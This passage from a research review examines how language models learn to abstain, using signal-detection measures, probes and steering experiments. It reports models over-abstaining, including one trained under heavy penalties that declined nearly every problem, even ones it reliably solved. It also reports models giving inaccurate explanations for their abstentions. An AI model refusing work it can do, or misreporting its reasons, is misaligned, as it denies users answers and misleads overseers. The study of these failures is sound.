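Training can target the criterion. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied whether models recognise when an action is warranted, such as using a humidifier in a dry room. They added a direction to a model's activations that made it more likely to act, then trained the original model to imitate this altered copy. In four models, this training moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, their term for discrimination. Supervised training on the correct answers raised sensitivity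 and also moved the criterion. Their questions test judgement about actions, not a model's knowledge of its own errors, but the results show that fine-tuning can produce either kind of change.

### When does abstaining pay?

How cautious a model should be depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

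p − λ(1 − p).

This is zero when λ = p/(1 − p). Above that penalty, abstaining scores higher. The model should therefore answer only if p > λ/(1 + λ), so its chance of being right must exceed 50% at λ = 1 and 75% at λ = 3. This is a version of Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with this reward and no probe on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They prompted the model to give a number, or to answer "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. On 2,000 training problems, sampled eight times each, the initial model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. The break-even penalty at this average accuracy is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

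They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value, and tested it on 500 other problems. The initial model abstained on 2% of them.

| Penalty λ | Runs | Success rate above which answering pays | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the threshold) | 2 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 (0.8 times) | 1 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times) | 1 | 75% | 6% |
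| 9.38 (four times) | 2 | 90% | at least 99% in both |

At the highest penalty, both runs abstained even on every problem that the initial model had solved in all eight samples.

As the penalty rose, the model went from answering almost everything to declining almost everything. A model that had learned its limits would have judged each problem separately against the success rate in the third column. At the lowest penalty, it would have declined problems it solved less than 37% of the time, or at most two times in eight. It would have declined more of the uncertain problems as the penalty rose, but even at the highest penalty it would have answered those it could solve more than 90% of the time.

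Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With a penalty of 9.38 for each wrong answer, it scores an average of 0.70 − 0.30 × 9.38 = −2.11 if it answers every problem and 0 if it abstains on every problem. If it can tell which problems it can solve, it scores 0.70 by answering only those. Abstaining on every problem is the best policy only for a model that can't tell which problems it can solve, or one with no problem above the required success rate.

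Solving a problem eight times out of eight doesn't prove that the true success rate exceeds 90%. A model with an 80% success rate on a problem would solve it all eight times about one time in six. So the model may have been right to decline some of these problems, but it is unlikely that all of them fell below the required rate.

Like RLOO, GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in these experiments, reinforces the responses that earn above-average rewards on a problem. This favours answering on problems the model nearly always solves, but each update also affects decisions on other problems, which may be why the model did not learn to separate reliable problems from uncertain ones. In a separate logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov found that, before training, an update moved the model's verdict almost equally on every problem, as if all of them shared one bias. If the same holds for "I don't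 know", updates from the many uncertain problems would also make the model abstain more on the reliable ones, so it would become more cautious without becoming more discerning. They did not measure this in the abstention runs. Once the model has stopped answering, recovery is difficult because no sampled response contains a right answer to reinforce. In the runs at the highest penalty, answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80.

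In the run at 1.25 times the threshold, the model kept answering because it improved. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, so answering became worthwhile on average. The model also showed a little discernment, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the initial model had solved at most five times in eight and on 1% of the rest. Abstaining would have been the better choice for the initial model on nearly all of the harder group, but the trained model had probably passed 75% on some of those problems.

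### Over-abstention on unanswerable questions

A high abstention rate on questions a model should decline is hard to interpret without the model's false-alarm rate. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for two ways of making a model abstain. Its experiments mostly use questions that nobody could answer as written, such as arithmetic problems with a missing number. Hits and false alarms therefore depend on whether the question is answerable, regardless of what the model knows. A hit is abstaining on an unanswerable question, and a false alarm, or over-abstention, is abstaining on an answerable one.

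Their training method, SURE, rewards correct answers and correct abstentions, and penalizes reasoning that continues after the model has detected that information is missing. They compared it with a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses linear probes on its activations during reasoning to predict whether the question is unanswerable. When the predicted probability passes a threshold, the software stops the reasoning and tells the model to abstain.

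On 1,000 held-out questions, abstention accuracy was 0.794 for the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking model, 0.792 for the probe method and 0.834 for SURE. These figures are close, but the probe method abstained on 33.3% of answerable questions and SURE on only 18.4%. If "abstention accuracy" here means the hit rate, d′ is about 1.2 for the probe method and 1.9 for SURE. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't give the original model's over-abstention rate, so their results don't show whether either method improved discrimination. The comparison also involves only one model.

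Their other results show the same trade-off. On 500 problems based on GSM8K, this model abstained on 87.2% of the unanswerable problems when trained with a simple penalty for long reasoning, compared with 72.6% when trained with SURE. But it got only 62.8% of the answerable problems right, compared with 76.2% for SURE. Longer SURE training made the model worse at both tasks, since an earlier checkpoint got 76.6% of the answerable problems right and abstained on 95.4% of the unanswerable ones.

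### Where d′ can mislead

d′ stays constant under a change of caution only if the evidence has the same scatter for right and wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this for three models on factual questions, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence. The scatter was unequal in all 42 conditions, and the estimated ratio for wrong to right answers ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 in the main results.

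This matters a great deal when comparing a model before and after training. Suppose the evidence behind the initial model's abstentions in the worked example has a ratio of 0.6. If training only lowers the threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches 33%, the hit rate rises to 77%, not 51%. d′ then rises from 0.46 to 1.17, although the model's evidence has not changed. The calculation assumes that abstention depends on evidence like Cacioli's, which nobody has established for abstention-trained models.

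A variant of d′ called d_a allows for unequal scatter, but estimating the ratio of the two scatters requires measurements at several levels of caution. AUROC is an alternative that requires no assumption about the distribution. The researcher can calculate it from the share of sampled responses in which the model abstains.

A simpler check is to give the initial model a more cautious prompt until its coverage matches that of the trained model. If the trained model then has a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate, it is more discerning than the prompted one, however the evidence is distributed. The prompt may have a small effect on discrimination. When Laubrock used prompts to bias models' judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a text, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, while d′ changed reliably in only three of them and by an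 average of 0.10 across the 14.

A rate of 0 or 1 causes a different problem, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies d′ to refusals of harmful requests, uses a common remedy called the log-linear correction. The correction adds 0.5 to the number of abstentions in each group and 1 to the number of questions. A model that abstains on all 150 questions it would get wrong then has a hit rate of 150.5/151, or 0.997.

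The correction makes d′ finite but not reliable. Suppose a model abstains on 496 of 500 problems, and its forced answers would be wrong on 150 of the 500. Its d′ is 0.48 if all four answers it gives are right, but −0.32 if two of them are wrong. For models that abstain on nearly everything, like those trained at the highest GSM8K penalty, a researcher should report the counts and not rely on d′. The margin of error is considerable even at moderate abstention rates. In the worked example with 1,000 questions, it is about 0.2 for the initial model's d′.

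Studies should report forced accuracy alongside any measure of discrimination, because the two can move in opposite directions. When Cacioli raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, the model's log-probabilities got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising by 0.07 to 0.15. But accuracy fell, in one model from 59.2% to 33.6% on TriviaQA.

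## Does abstention follow knowledge or a cue that usually goes with it?

A high d′ shows that a model's abstentions correspond to its errors on the tested questions, but it doesn't show what the decisions to abstain depend on. Some easily recognized feature of the questions may predict success almost as well as knowledge does. The subject's fame is an obvious candidate, because facts about famous people appear in web text far more often than facts about obscure ones. A correctness probe can pick up the same feature. The probe's predictions and the model's decisions to answer or abstain then match each other and, on familiar kinds of questions, the gold labels too.

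Suppose a model answers every question about a famous person and declines every question about an obscure one. The probe gives every famous person the same high score and every obscure one the same low score.

| Subject | Forced answer right | Forced answer wrong | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 450 | 50 | answers |
| Obscure | 50 | 450 | abstains |

The probe has an AUROC of 0.90, and probe-measured abstention is 100%. The model's hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, so d′ is 2.56, higher than for the discerning model in the earlier example. New questions from the same source or a refitted probe would give the same results. But the model makes the wrong decision on all 100 questions where fame and the model's knowledge don't match.

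A text-only baseline could miss this, because a classifier can't determine from word counts whether an unfamiliar name is famous, but it can from Wikipedia page views. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that each of 22 models assigned to the names, and found an average rank correlation of 0.70. Page views are therefore a good but imperfect measure of how familiar a name is to a model, and a probe should have to improve on them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) applies the same standard, with signals in the model's output as the baseline.

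### Recalling the subject without knowing the answer

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' internal states reflect truth or only recall. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, then graded the answers.

They divided the wrong answers into two kinds. In an associated hallucination, the model draws on something it has learned about the subject but still gets the answer wrong, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears in texts about him. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned little about the subject and produces a plausible answer, such as that a Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

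To tell them apart, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The model's activations for associated hallucinations resembled those for right answers. At the subject's name, the activations were about equally large for both, but in the middle layers they were up to 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations. At the last token, in layer 25, the activations varied widely within both groups, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. Those for unassociated hallucinations were more alike, at about 0.5.

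Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals separated right answers from each kind of error. The first three rows show probes on Llama's internal states, and the last two show single-number signals.

| Signal | AUROC against associated hallucinations | AUROC against unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
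| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, identified unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the probes did. Agreement among five sampled answers showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.84. A reward for agreement, like An and Xu's, would therefore have the same weakness.

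A probe can have a high overall AUROC and still do no better than chance on associated hallucinations. These made up 16% of Llama's errors, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 against the unassociated errors and 0.50 against the associated ones would still have an overall AUROC of 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.50, or about 0.86. Associated hallucinations were about 1% of the errors on the least-viewed subjects and 29% of those on the most-viewed, so testing a probe mainly on obscure people will overstate how well it works on famous ones. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting detection results separately for each kind of error.

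### Teaching a model to refuse each kind of error

The same division mattered when they trained Llama to abstain. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, with refusals as the targets, and 1,000 it had answered correctly, with its own answers as the targets. They then tested it on 200 other questions of each kind. The model refused 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations but 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

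The model was no more likely to refuse an associated error than a right answer (28% against 29.5%), so its d′ was about zero for associated errors, compared with about 1.45 for unassociated ones. If these refusal rates hold at every level of popularity, its overall hit rate would be 81% on the least-viewed subjects and 66% on the most-viewed, even though it decides the same way for both.

Training on associated hallucinations did not solve the problem. After the same procedure with 1,000 of them, the model refused 33% of new questions that lead to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that lead to unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the activations behind associated hallucinations, which are so varied that they share no pattern the model could learn.

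If a probe mostly detects recall, a model trained on its labels could also miss associated errors, which are wrong answers that draw on what the model recalls about the subject. In GeoDe, An and colleagues keep only the questions farthest from the probe's boundary. With such a probe, most of the "I don't know" targets would come from questions about unfamiliar subjects, while many associated errors would be labeled "success", and the model would be trained to answer those questions.

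### Is there any sign of truth beyond recall?

The title of the paper by Cheang and colleagues says that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, and the qualifier matters because the best probe's AUROC against associated errors was 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72), clearly above chance. Page views can't explain this result, because they were at chance on the same task. The probe read only the final layer, so another layer might do better. But some of the 0.69 could come from the type of question, if the model was right more often about, say, dates than about who someone's father was.

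Associated errors also resemble right answers partly by definition. The researchers counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject's name at least as much as the average right answer does. They acknowledge that this affects the resemblance in attention, but treat the activations as independent evidence. The last token gets its information about the subject through attention, so its activations are not fully independent evidence.

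Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B suggest a stronger correctness signal. When he removed refusals and tested only attempted answers, the probe still beat the best baseline built from question features by 21 percentage points on PopQA, whose questions cover subjects of widely varying popularity, and by 18 points on TriviaQA. These margins may still partly reflect familiarity. To rule out popularity, Kazei also fitted a probe only on obscure questions. The gain was 12 points, but it was consistent with zero when he resampled the questions.

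*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity directly by fitting probes on twelve models to separate 1,200 real Polish people and places from 240 invented ones, using activations at the end of the question. In two of the models, Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the familiarity score still helped predict errors after controlling for page views and subject area. The score may reflect real knowledge of the answer. However, page views only approximate what a model saw in training, and the score may just be a better measure of that exposure.

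Qwen3-14B also shows that a model can recognize a name without knowing much about the subject. The probe could separate real names from invented ones, yet the model's answers were right at most 16% of the time, even for the most-viewed tenth of the real subjects. If the model answered whenever it recognized a name, it would usually be wrong.

Evidence on the fame of the subject is also mixed. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) reports that models caught more false sentences where they also gave more correct answers, which seems to conflict with the finding that errors on familiar subjects are the hardest to detect. But the median rate at which the false sentences matched what the model would have written itself was about 3%, so most were not the model's own associated errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two scientists and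 made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Fame is therefore one possible cue, and a researcher has to test for it in each model.

### Refusals that follow a date

The clearest case of abstention following a cue comes from Qwen3-1.7B, which Kazei tested on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

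| Questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

All 147 refusals were responses to questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Difficulty alone doesn't explain this. The model refused 30% of the later questions and none of the obscure earlier ones, even though its accuracy was similar on both: 28% on the later questions it attempted and 33% on the obscure earlier ones.

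A date after the cutoff is a sensible reason to abstain, but the model never abstained for any other reason, even though it gave 156 wrong answers about earlier events. Its refusals would look like self-knowledge on a test that mixed well-known facts with recent events.

The date was only one influence on refusals, because the model did not refuse most of the later questions. Among the later questions that it refused or got wrong, a probe predicted refusals 9.6 points better than the wording did. The choice of questions also favoured the pattern somewhat, since 330 of the later ones came from files written to elicit refusals. Kazei had not verified the gold answers to 400 of the later questions, but a wrong gold answer can't change whether the model refused.

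Llama 3.2 3B refused about 63% of the PopQA questions, while Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%, so Llama's abstention evidently doesn't require a recent date.

### Refusals that follow an instruction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found a cue in the prompt. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. In their main experiments, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on mathematical problems with no solution rose from 5.5% to between 74% and 78%, depending on how they handled the model's reasoning.

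In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues instructed the model in half of the training prompts to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. They conclude that the ability to refuse was tied to the instruction, and they advise developers to include such an instruction in the system prompt.

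Despite this result, the model may still recognize unanswerable questions but have learned to say so only when the prompt allows it. Reinforcement learning could produce this behavior if the original model almost never refused without the instruction, because there would be almost no refusals to reward. A probe could then still correctly predict which questions the model should decline, even though the model answered all of them.

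The fame, date and instruction cues concern text, but *TRAPSBench* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that process video. The models abstained far more readily when a tunnel or wall hid the outcome than when the video ended before the outcome, although the answer was missing in both cases.

Asking the model for its reasons is unlikely to reveal the cue. Ling and colleagues asked models why they had chosen "Unknown" on logic problems that all had a definite answer. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the explanation was that the problem was unanswerable.

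### Early evidence from R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. They trained models on half the subject areas of two question sets, Pararel and MMLU, and tested them on the other half. In the version they used for these tests, the model answers and then adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure".

The table shows average precision, out of 100, on subject areas outside the training data. Average precision ranks the answers by confidence and averages the accuracy at successive cut-off points.

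| Model | Pararel, R-Tuning | Pararel, ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning had the higher average precision in four of the six comparisons, but by a wide margin only on the largest model. Average precision also depends on accuracy, since a random ranking scores about as high as the share of right answers. The differences could therefore come partly from better answers rather than better judgement. When the researchers trained on five question sets together and tested on a sixth, R-Tuning again had the higher average precision.

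They also reported refusal rates of 87% to 99% on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as questions about made-up concepts. Those sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused anything odd would have done just as well. In An and Xu's later test, the R-Tuned model did much worse on TriviaQA than on Pararel, which is another reason to doubt that the skill is general.

### Tests that separate knowledge from a cue

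Each explanation predicts different behaviour when the cue and the knowledge come apart.

| Test | Abstention follows knowledge | Abstention follows familiarity | Abstention follows wording or dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure subjects the model gets right and famous ones it gets wrong | Answers the obscure, declines the famous | Declines the obscure, answers the famous | No consistent difference |
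| Paraphrase that leaves the forced answer unchanged | Same decision | Same decision | Decision changes with the cue |
| New domain | Discrimination largely holds | Discrimination holds only if fame predicts success there | Discrimination falls if the cue is absent |
| One newly taught fact | Answers that fact only | Still declines it, or answers everything about the subject | Still declines if the cue remains |

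**Obscure and famous subjects.** The researcher asks the model about very obscure and very famous subjects without letting it abstain, then keeps the obscure questions it reliably gets right and the famous ones it reliably gets wrong. The measure is the model's abstention rate on the famous questions minus its rate on the obscure ones. A perfect abstainer scores +100 points, and the model in the opening example scores −100.

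In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, Llama was right about only 5% of the least-viewed subjects. At that rate, finding 200 suitable questions for the obscure group would mean testing about 4,000. Repeated sampling is especially important here, because lucky guesses could make up a large share of so few right answers.

Kazei's data contain both groups, with 51 obscure questions that Qwen3-1.7B got right and 54 well-known ones that it got wrong. The model refused none of them, which suggests that its refusals follow the date rather than fame. Brzezinka found signs of a familiarity cue in Gemma-4-12B, which refused to answer about 7 of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those with lower familiarity scores. Only forcing the model to answer would show whether those refusals avoided errors. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that models refuse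 by default and that recognizing a name suppresses refusal, sometimes when the model lacks the fact.

Invented subjects are a convenient addition but can't replace this test, because a model neither recognizes them nor knows anything about them. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. A familiarity cue would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of knowledge about the rare concepts.

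Rewording a question can show whether the model is responding to a cue. For example, the researcher can reword a question about the 2025 Academy Awards to ask about the 97th Academy Awards, which removes the year. If the model declines only the version with the year, but gives the same answer to both when forced to answer, the year is acting as a cue. The researcher can also add "It is now 2026" to a question about an old film and check whether the model starts to decline. Some decisions will change by chance, so the researcher should also repeat the original wording and count how many decisions change.

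Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on the instruction. Brzezinka ran one on probes by switching the question from Polish to English while keeping the same name. On subjects used to fit them, the probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC. On new subjects, the Bielik models' probes kept 98% to 100%, but the Gemma models' probes kept only 74% to 93%. Even if every probe had kept its full AUROC, the test would have ruled out only a dependence on the question's language, because the name and its fame stayed the same.

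**New domains.** The researcher collects new forced answers in each domain and compares d′ across them. Kazei tried the equivalent for correctness probes, fitting them on one question set and applying them unchanged to two others. On average, Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, while Qwen's and Gemma's lost all of it. Llama's result rules out cues peculiar to one question set, but a probe that detects familiarity could also transfer well if questions about familiar subjects are easier in all three sets.

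A better choice is a domain where the suspected cue no longer predicts accuracy. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2's claims rose with the popularity of the subject, from 37% to 48%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 69% to 62%. If GPT-5.4 had declined to make claims about the less popular subjects, it would have withheld its more accurate claims. The researcher therefore has to check how the cue relates to accuracy in the model being tested.

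### Teaching the model one fact

Changing what the model knows, while keeping the question the same, gives the most direct test. In the example at the start, Mistral 7B Instruct said it did not know when Victoria of the German royal family was born. If a researcher teaches it that she was born in 1840, it should stop abstaining on her birth year but still decline questions about her that it can't answer. The test has four steps:

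1. Choose facts that the model declines and gets wrong when forced to answer, leaving out any used in its abstention training.
2. Pick half of the people at random and teach the model one fact about each, using plain statements and not the test questions.
3. Confirm with forced answers that the model has learned those facts and has not also learned the others.
4. Measure abstention again on the taught facts, on other facts about the same people, and on facts about the people left out.

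Suppose abstention starts at 90% on all three groups, and training lowers it to 20% on the taught facts, 80% on other facts about the same people and 82% on the people left out. Of the 70-point fall on the taught facts, 8 points reflect a general loss of caution, because abstention fell by as much on the people left out, about whom the model learned nothing. Another 2 points come with greater familiarity with the person. The remaining 60 are specific to the taught facts, as we would expect if abstention follows knowledge.

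The control groups matter because fine-tuning on confident statements could make the model more likely to answer any question, and could also change related knowledge. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same questions before and after teaching it new facts. This is close to the design needed here, but the paper focuses on the errors that such updates spread. As its title indicates, popular knowledge spreads more of them, so obscure facts with few connections are the safer choice for this test.

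If forced answers show that the model has learned a fact but it still declines the question when allowed to, its abstention has not changed to match its knowledge. The researcher can then compare the probe's scores for the taught facts with its scores for other facts about the same people. If the probe tracks correctness, its scores should rise for the taught facts and stay low for the others, whereas if it tracks familiarity, they should rise for both or neither.

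## Does the model act on the signal that the probe reads?

A probe may track real knowledge and still read a signal that doesn't affect the model's decisions. Researchers call information decodable if a classifier can recover it from the activations. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Changing the activations

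The usual method is steering. Let v be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. At one layer and token, the researcher replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets the strength of the push. The later layers then run as usual on h′, and the model writes its reply. If abstention depends on what the probe reads, a push towards "wrong" should make the model abstain more often, and a push towards "right" should make it abstain less.

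Any large push can disturb a model, so the researcher also needs to push equally far along random directions. One random direction is a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. With 20 random directions, the probe's direction would have the largest effect by chance only about one time in 21.

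Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but the model may not normally rely on it. Removing the direction tests that reliance more directly. The researcher replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the component that the probe reads, and checks whether the model still abstains on the same questions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers removed decodable features without affecting the model's behaviour.

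A null result along v doesn't prove that the model ignores correctness, because the probe's weights may miss the features that affect the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a truth probe, using prompts that told the model to be truthful or deceptive. They split the activations into separate features and intervened on selected ones. Intervening on the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. This rose to 17.6% when they selected features by how active they were as well as by alignment.

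It also matters which behaviour the researcher measures. A direction that stands for "this answer is right" contains no information about the year A. A. Milne was born, so there is little reason to expect adding it to produce the correct year. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with three million parameters on a version of Countdown that makes backtracking explicit. By the end of the reasoning, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. But steering did not consistently improve the reasoning, even along directions optimized to make right answers more likely. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same outcome in small tests of seven ways to choose a direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did find a significant effect from a learned correctness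 direction on 617 questions, and almost none from a random direction. None of these results shows whether such a direction could control abstention.

Directions that represent a particular answer are more effective. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, the model has to recall which task belongs to which entity in the prompt. They pushed the activations from the model's answer towards the answer the probe read. On the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, an open model, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random direction corrected 21. At a much earlier checkpoint, it corrected 56 of 298 errors, but overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%. Steering must therefore also have made about 63 correct answers wrong, which a test that counts only corrected errors would miss.

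### Steering confidence when the model can abstain

The best evidence on abstention comes from models that were not trained against a probe. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is a four-phase study of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to four-option multiple choice.

In Phase 1 the models had to pick an option and could not abstain. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. They took the probability that the model gave to its chosen option and rescaled it, using separate questions, to match the model's accuracy. They also measured verbal confidence by showing the model its own answer and asking it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

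Phase 2 added a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in Phase 1 predicted when it abstained much better than the question's difficulty, wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, although it was worse than the rescaled probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

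Although GPT-4o used its confidence in deciding when to abstain, its abstentions only weakly separated the questions it would have got wrong from those it would have got right. It gave 637 right and 363 wrong answers in Phase 1, and 300 right and 134 wrong in Phase 2. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it declined 229 of the 363 questions it had got wrong (a 63% hit rate) and 337 of the 637 it had got right (a 53% false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of only about 0.26.

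Kumaran and colleagues ran the steering test, Phase 3, only on Gemma 3 27B because steering requires access to the activations. They began with questions that the model had answered correctly while free to abstain. For each question, they calculated a margin, which is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt separately for 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. They then added this direction or its reverse to the activations on 500 other questions.

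| | Strongest push towards low confidence | No steering | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 66.5% | 28.2% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | not given | 53.7% |

Steering changed abstention by almost 60 points, and steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, which would be surprising if it had merely disrupted the model. However, the comparison was with the unsteered model, not with steering in random directions. The share of all questions answered correctly rises from about 20% at one end of the table to 50% at the other. The model was therefore right on roughly half of the extra questions it answered, not far below its 59.2% accuracy on those it answered even at low confidence, so steering mainly moved the criterion.

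Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to find out how steering changed abstention. The analysis divides the total effect c into two indirect paths and a direct remainder:

c = c′ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.

Each a is the effect of steering on an intermediate variable, and each b is that variable's effect on abstention. One variable is the shift in confidence, which is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The other is the change in policy, which is the change in how likely the model is to abstain at the same level of confidence.

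The total effect was −0.82 in log-odds of abstention per unit of steering. The path through confidence contributed −0.55, or 67%, and the path through policy −0.22, or 26%. The direct effect was −0.32, which is more than the remaining 7%. The three parts add up to more than the total because the formula isn't exact for log-odds, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge.

The 67% also depends on how confidence is defined. The model picks its most probable option, so it abstains whenever abstaining is more probable than every answer. The confidence variable includes the probability of abstaining, so a push that only made abstaining more probable would count as a shift in confidence. The steering direction has the same problem because it comes from the same margin. The experiment shows that Gemma has an internal direction that strongly controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that this direction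 represents confidence in the answer.

In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more at higher thresholds, and their Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions they declined. But the models did not follow the thresholds exactly. For example, when GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording of the instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold.

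These results make it plausible that a model can base abstention on an internal estimate of confidence without special training, but they don't show that a correctness probe reads that estimate. When Kumaran and colleagues fitted a correctness probe to Gemma's activations from Phase 1, it reached an AUROC of only 0.59. After they accounted for the two confidence measures, its scores predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). The activations themselves predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the same adjustment, so they contained information closely related to the decision to abstain that the correctness probe had not learned to read.

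A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Models first answered and rated their confidence, and only later were asked whether to commit to the answer or abstain. In four models without extended reasoning, ratings on the ten-phrase scale predicted abstention better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. In the Gemma models, the activations after the answer already predicted the later decision, and the directions for decision and correctness were roughly at right angles. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to verbal confidence changed how often it abstained. This direction came from activations recorded before any mention of abstaining, so this test avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering test. The result also shows that a direction can influence abstention without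 predicting well which answers are right.

### Steering before and after training on a probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy steered a model before and after training it on a probe's score. They added the probe's direction at the end of the model's written reasoning on 97 Countdown problems, let the model continue, and measured its accuracy. In the table, "before" is the checker-trained model, and "after" is the same model at the end of run A, when its accuracy had collapsed.

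| Strength α | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.577 | – | 0.237 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.639 | 0.253 | 0.211 |
| 1.0 | 0.598 | 0.577 | 0.253 | 0.170 |
| 2.0 | 0.515 | 0.546 | 0.175 | 0.227 |

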